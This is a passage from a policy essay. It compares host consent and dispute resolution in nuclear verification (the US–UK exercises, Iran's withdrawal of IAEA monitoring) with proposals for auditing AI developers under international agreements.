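The weights help to compare devices that a host might admit, but they can hide a reason for refusing one. Suppose device A scores a perfect 1 for both proof and secrecy but 0 for practical acceptability, because it is unsafe near explosives. Device B scores 0.8, 0.8 and 1. Their totals are:

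A = 0.455 × 1 + 0.455 × 1 + 0.091 × 0 = 0.91

B = 0.455 × 0.8 + 0.455 × 0.8 + 0.091 × 1 ≈ 0.82

Device A scores highest, although no warhead plant would allow it on site. A host therefore has to decide which devices meet its minimum requirements before comparing their scores.

The Nuclear Material Identification System, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, is particularly good at confirming what a sealed container holds. It works best when it fires neutrons into the container and measures what comes out. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the radiation from such methods requires shielding and areas that staff have to leave, so American and British weapons plants have approved them only for limited use. A plant with strict radiation limits may well have to refuse the measurement most useful to the inspector.

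Hosts also differ over how much their own staff may say. When American visitors toured Burghfield in an exercise in 2002, the British plant let selected employees answer questions after a briefing. The visitors asked some searching questions, but nobody revealed a secret. When British visitors came to Pantex in 2006, the American plant was more cautious and prepared scripted answers. The scripts protected information, but they made the visitors wonder at first whether the people reading them really worked there. The visitors became more confident as the staff answered more questions. Pantex could not have given that much access to visitors who lacked security clearance, and inspectors from a rival state would be unlikely to get it.

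### An argument between allies

The US–UK Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise of 2010 and 2011 tested whether two nuclear-armed states could agree on how to monitor the dismantlement of a warhead. The United States played Tachonia, the inspector, and the United Kingdom played Avalonia, the host. According to *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016), the two fictional countries first negotiated which equipment to use to measure and track the warhead, then the procedures for using it.

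The preparations took about 18 months. They included a familiarisation visit and two joint working groups, one on measurements and the other on tracking and sealing items. In November 2011, the Tachonian inspectors came to a working nuclear building at Burghfield to monitor the dismantlement of a realistic mock weapon containing real fissile material and imitation explosives.

*The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* describes how the teams developed and used a boundary of cameras, seals, tamper-indicating panels and radiation detectors around the work area. The inspectors could account for what went in and came out, so they had less need to watch the secret work inside.

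The National Nuclear Security Administration's report concludes that the exercise reinforced the case for international cooperation on sensitive verification. Hauck, from Los Alamos, and Russell, from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, also described a quarrel between inspectors and hosts over authentication. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes their account at length. The inspectors had assumed that authentication was their responsibility alone, and did not expect to have to explain why they wanted a particular test or recommended for or against a piece of equipment. The hosts expected an equal say, because a badly handled check could make an honest country fail.

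The authentication work was supposed to create confidence in the equipment. When the hosts asked to take part and wanted reasons, the inspectors found this "intrusive and controlling" and rebuffed them. This made the hosts less confident that the inspectors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

The hosts had good reason to worry. One of the American instruments, TRADS, estimates the minimum mass of plutonium in an object, and the exercise showed that this estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the object. A wrong assumption could make a genuine warhead seem to contain too little plutonium. The two countries measured the mock weapon again in 2013, partly to better understand the exercise's results.

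The inspectors may also have had a good reason for saying little, since explaining every test would show a cheating host what the tests leave out. The two sides could have reduced the problem by agreeing beforehand which decisions the inspectors had to justify and which they could keep to themselves, such as the random choice of a unit. Instead, they discovered their difference in the middle of the work, like the British and Norwegian teams who disagreed about the meaning of "the facility".

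These allies had quarrelled like this before. During the negotiations for the 2002 visit to Burghfield, several minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust before the teams began to compromise. In 2006, both sides brought experienced negotiators, and the talks went smoothly. Practice evidently helps, but the 2011 teams still met a disagreement they had not prepared for, even though neither country had anything at stake beyond the exercise.

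### How Iran withdrew its consent

In January 2016, Iran began to allow much more monitoring than its basic safeguards agreement with the IAEA required. This was part of a deal with six world powers that limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors could visit more places at short notice. The agency used electronic seals and an online enrichment monitor, and it used cameras to monitor workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

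The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In December 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop the additional monitoring unless sanctions were eased, which it did in February 2021. The cameras continued recording under a temporary arrangement, but Iran kept the recordings and would give them to the agency only if the sanctions were lifted.

Both sides used the monitoring arrangement as leverage. Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran* reports that Western governments planned to have the IAEA's board rebuke Iran in September 2021, but dropped the plan after Iran agreed to prolong some of the monitoring. In June 2022 the board criticised Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 cameras but kept those that its basic agreement required.

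The agency could still inspect the declared enrichment plants, but it lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran had made. It could not recover this by counting the centrifuges in those plants, because Iran might have put others elsewhere.

After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency pulled its inspectors out for their safety, and Iran suspended all remaining cooperation. *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (Massoud, 2025) reports that Iran accused the agency of helping the attackers. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, rejected this, saying nobody could believe that one of its reports would trigger a military attack.

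Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo in September 2025 on resuming inspections. By November, the IAEA (2025) had reported inspections at many of the facilities unaffected by the attacks. But according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the agency also found that Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement.

A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June, after a memorandum set out principles for ending the war, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead. No inspections took place at the bombed sites. In September the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, Grossi told the council in October that inspectors also lacked access to undamaged facilities.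 The exception was the Bushehr power plant, where Iran was even discussing safeguards equipment for moving spent fuel into dry storage.

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes the agency's confidential report of 13 November. Iran refused to discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks, but reaffirmed its commitment to resuming them when legal and practical conditions allowed. It also worried about confidentiality because the United States had offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

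Six days later, at a board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

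### What the agency can no longer conclude

Before the strikes, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 they had not checked it for 17 months. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the agency as "not able to conclude" that nobody had diverted declared material to other uses. The European Union points out that the agency also cannot rule out further enrichment since June 2025.

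This does not mean that the agency has found a diversion. In October 2025, Grossi said that the agency saw nothing to suggest substantive work at the bombed sites. But it has no measurements to confirm that the uranium is still there, and it does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about this plant in June 2025, and inspectors cancelled their first visit because the bombing began on the day it was planned.

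If inspectors do return, they may have trouble interpreting what they find. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Iran's stockpile therefore amounted to:

440 kg × 0.60 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 bombs

If inspectors found a tenth less than the old figure, the missing material could be buried in a collapsed tunnel, or someone could have taken enough for one bomb. If inspectors had kept up the monthly checks, they would at least know how much was there just before each attack.

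Iran's treaty obligation to accept safeguards has remained in force throughout the dispute, which shows how little a legal obligation can do when a host refuses access. The dispute also shows that a host may stop accepting monitoring for reasons that better equipment would not remove. The cameras did not cause the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal, and more secure cameras would not have eased Iran's fear of being bombed. Iran's claim that inspections helped the attackers is unproven, but a host may act on such a fear without proof.

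### What an AI host would weigh

Some of an AI developer's secrets lose their sensitivity much faster than a warhead's design does. A training method that gives a company an advantage this year may be common knowledge in two years. The company might therefore accept an audit of old records more readily than one of current work. An audit of old records would help establish a pattern of compliance but would give little warning of a violation. But customers' private messages and national-security work can stay sensitive for much longer.

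States would also worry about physical attack. Satellites can detect a large data centre, but chip inventories and workload records could show a rival which building to strike first. After the strikes on Iran, any state that expects a war may hesitate to give an international agency these records.

Data centres also change faster than nuclear plants. Safety and security procedures at warhead plants hardly change, which makes it hard to introduce new equipment but lets an approved device stay in use for a long time. The Trilateral Initiative's host states expected to need up to 18 months to review the IAEA's equipment. In that time, a data centre could install a new generation of chips and change its software many times. If every change required a new approval, the developer would have to delay upgrades or run the upgraded systems unmonitored. The developer would therefore probably prefer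 a simple tap outside the servers to a device that depended on their internal design.

Cankaya's working paper for MIRI suggests keeping the cost of verification below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For a cluster with $10 billion of hardware, these limits are $1 billion and $100 million. Lost performance could easily cost more than the monitoring equipment. If monitoring slowed the cluster by 2%, the developer would lose the use of about $200 million worth of hardware, twice the stricter limit. The American laboratories' weights, which assign 1.3% to cost, might therefore be a poor guide for a company that sells computing time.

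Legal authority may be the hardest difference to overcome between nuclear and AI monitoring. Governments own the warheads and can decide who enters the plants, whereas an AI training run may involve a developer, a separate cloud company, and customers in several countries. Daley expects national law to bind the companies in any agreement and points out that chip makers, export-control authorities and intelligence agencies would also have to carry out parts of it. Each has its own secrets to protect. A government that signs without securing their cooperation could breach the agreement because a private owner refuses access to a server room.

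### Resolving a false flag

Even a willing host will withdraw its consent if it has no fair way to clear itself. Nuclear practice offers several steps for doing so, although the parties to the Trilateral Initiative never settled what would follow an unexpected red lamp. The two sides can first test the machine on a known sample while the disputed object stays under joint seal. They can then measure the object with an instrument that works differently. If neither test settles the matter, the host can supply documents or allow more access. In civil safeguards, a dispute the inspectors cannot resolve goes to the IAEA's board and finally to the Security Council.

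In a 2005 exercise called Rocky Ridge, American and British specialists measured objects without knowing what was in them, then compared the results with a set of declarations. For each declaration, the group had to agree whether the evidence was consistent with it, inconsistent with it, or neutral. They learned what the objects were only afterwards. The neutral verdict was helpful for borderline results because it let the group say "cannot tell" without accusing anybody. No single technique confirmed every declared property, which is a good reason to have a second one ready before a dispute starts.

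Auditor in a box keeps a developer's appeal inside the sealed environment, which protects secrets better than sending in inspectors. But if the model that raised the flag also reviews the appeal, the review is more like repeating a measurement with the same instrument than checking it with a second one, and the model may repeat its mistake.

A better sequence might start with a known test case to show that the system is running properly. A different model that both sides had accepted could then read the original record and the appeal evidence. If the models disagreed, a few cleared people could read the disputed passage in the host's building and return one of the three Rocky Ridge verdicts. The 2011 quarrel suggests that the developer should have a right to ask why the inspector rejects its explanation, and that the agreement should list which reasons the inspector must give.

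The parties would have to limit the number of neutral verdicts, or a cheating developer could write its records so vaguely that nobody could decide. They would also need deadlines. If the auditor flags a training run that has 60 days left, and the developer may bring three appeals of 20 days each, the run finishes on the day the last appeal ends. Daley warns that a regime which detects a violation after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

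Stopping the run at the first flag would prevent this, but false flags could be common, and an honest developer would then lose weeks of computing time. One compromise is to let the training continue but keep the model's weights inside the monitored network until the appeal ends. This delays the developer's use of the model without wasting the work, although it relies on the network monitoring to keep the weights in.

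If a flag is upheld after every appeal, the dispute becomes political, and AI rivals have no obvious body to take it to. When the Security Council took up Iran's case in October 2026, Russia and China voted against putting it on the agenda. In a dispute between the United States and China, either could veto any Council action against itself. Daley suggests agreeing on graduated responses that each side could apply on its own, such as closer inspection followed by suspending market access.

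### What AI developers have accepted so far

Leading AI companies accepted more outside scrutiny in 2026, but mostly in the form of promises. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, as the news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*. An embedded evaluator could check whether an auditing system receives the real records. Auditor in a box also relies on a person for this check.

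Later that month, six companies signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (Associated Press, 2026) described it as self-policing. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, which gives audits a firmer basis than a company's promise, but a state legislature cannot open a laboratory in Beijing to inspectors or set the terms on which a Chinese inspector might visit one in California.

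Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue* that the two countries have also agreed to a new channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. These talks could eventually define what a "training run" is, but they give neither government access to the other's records.

A technical trial described in *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) came closer to the work of an AI auditor. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Each could keep its own data from the others. This improves on the usual arrangement, in which outside evaluators can only ask a model questions and read the answers.

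None of these is a treaty inspection by a rival. Anthropic can accept an evaluator or a British institute without admitting anyone whose government is trying to overtake the United States, and a company that dislikes a voluntary arrangement can leave it. The commitments show that developers will tolerate outsiders near some of their secrets, but they are much weaker evidence about whether Washington or Beijing would tolerate inspectors from the other.

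### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors might have to visit, which would also give them a chance to spy. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, observes that no expert had calculated either one.

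He argues that this problem would be worse for AI because attempts to solve one part aggravate another. An inspector needs information to confirm compliance, but the host restricts it for fear of espionage. This leaves doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand more proof. More proof requires more access, which makes the host more afraid.

Better technology may not reassure hosts, because even yes-or-no answers can reveal more as they accumulate. If a developer reports each month only whether it did a large training run, the inspector has 24 answers after two years. If "yes" appears about every five months, the inspector has learned how often the developer starts a new model. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power use, this could help predict the next release. A host also has to consider what more capable AI systems might be able to infer ten years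 from now from the stored answers.

Opponents can also turn a real technical doubt into an impossible standard. During the test-ban debate, scientists knew that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would hide a test depended on the rock, the construction and the other signs it would leave. Opponents of the ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of evasion as reason to reject the ban. AI negotiators could face the same argument over training runs split among several small data centres, or over new methods that achieve more with less computation.

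Harack gives the best answer to the first part of this argument. Cryptographic methods and protected hardware can let the inspector see only a result, so the host can provide more assurance without showing more records. The same methods can hide the inspector's tests from the host, which matters if a test contains dangerous biological knowledge or if a developer could train a model to pass it.

But Harack accepts that today's protected hardware might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. To protect their secrets, he proposes a data centre that both sides oversee. It would work much like Cankaya's auditing environment, and both are still only proposals. His claim that all parties can inspect code and prove it correct applies better to a short conventional program than to a language model.

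A narrow result also does not stop an inspector from learning something over many months, or a politician from demanding a stricter standard. Daley proposes partial remedies for both. To limit what the inspector learns, he wants the channel that carries the verdict to be technically separate from other information, with records that let the host check what the inspector collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, though not with a state as the adversary. To discourage unfounded demands for a stricter standard, he wants a jointly trusted panel to test proposed ways of cheating and publish how likely they are to work, so that anyone who demands more access has to point to evidence.

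Joint testing could begin before a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, because after two decades the agreed methods would apply to a technology that no longer existed.

His argument is strongest against an agreement that tries to exclude every possible violation, but governments can agree to less. In 1963 they left underground tests out of the test ban treaty and banned those they could monitor without sending inspectors. An early agreement on AI might similarly cover only the largest declared data centres, where answering a few fixed questions would reveal relatively little. It would miss smaller and hidden sites, and the two governments would have to decide whether they could accept that.
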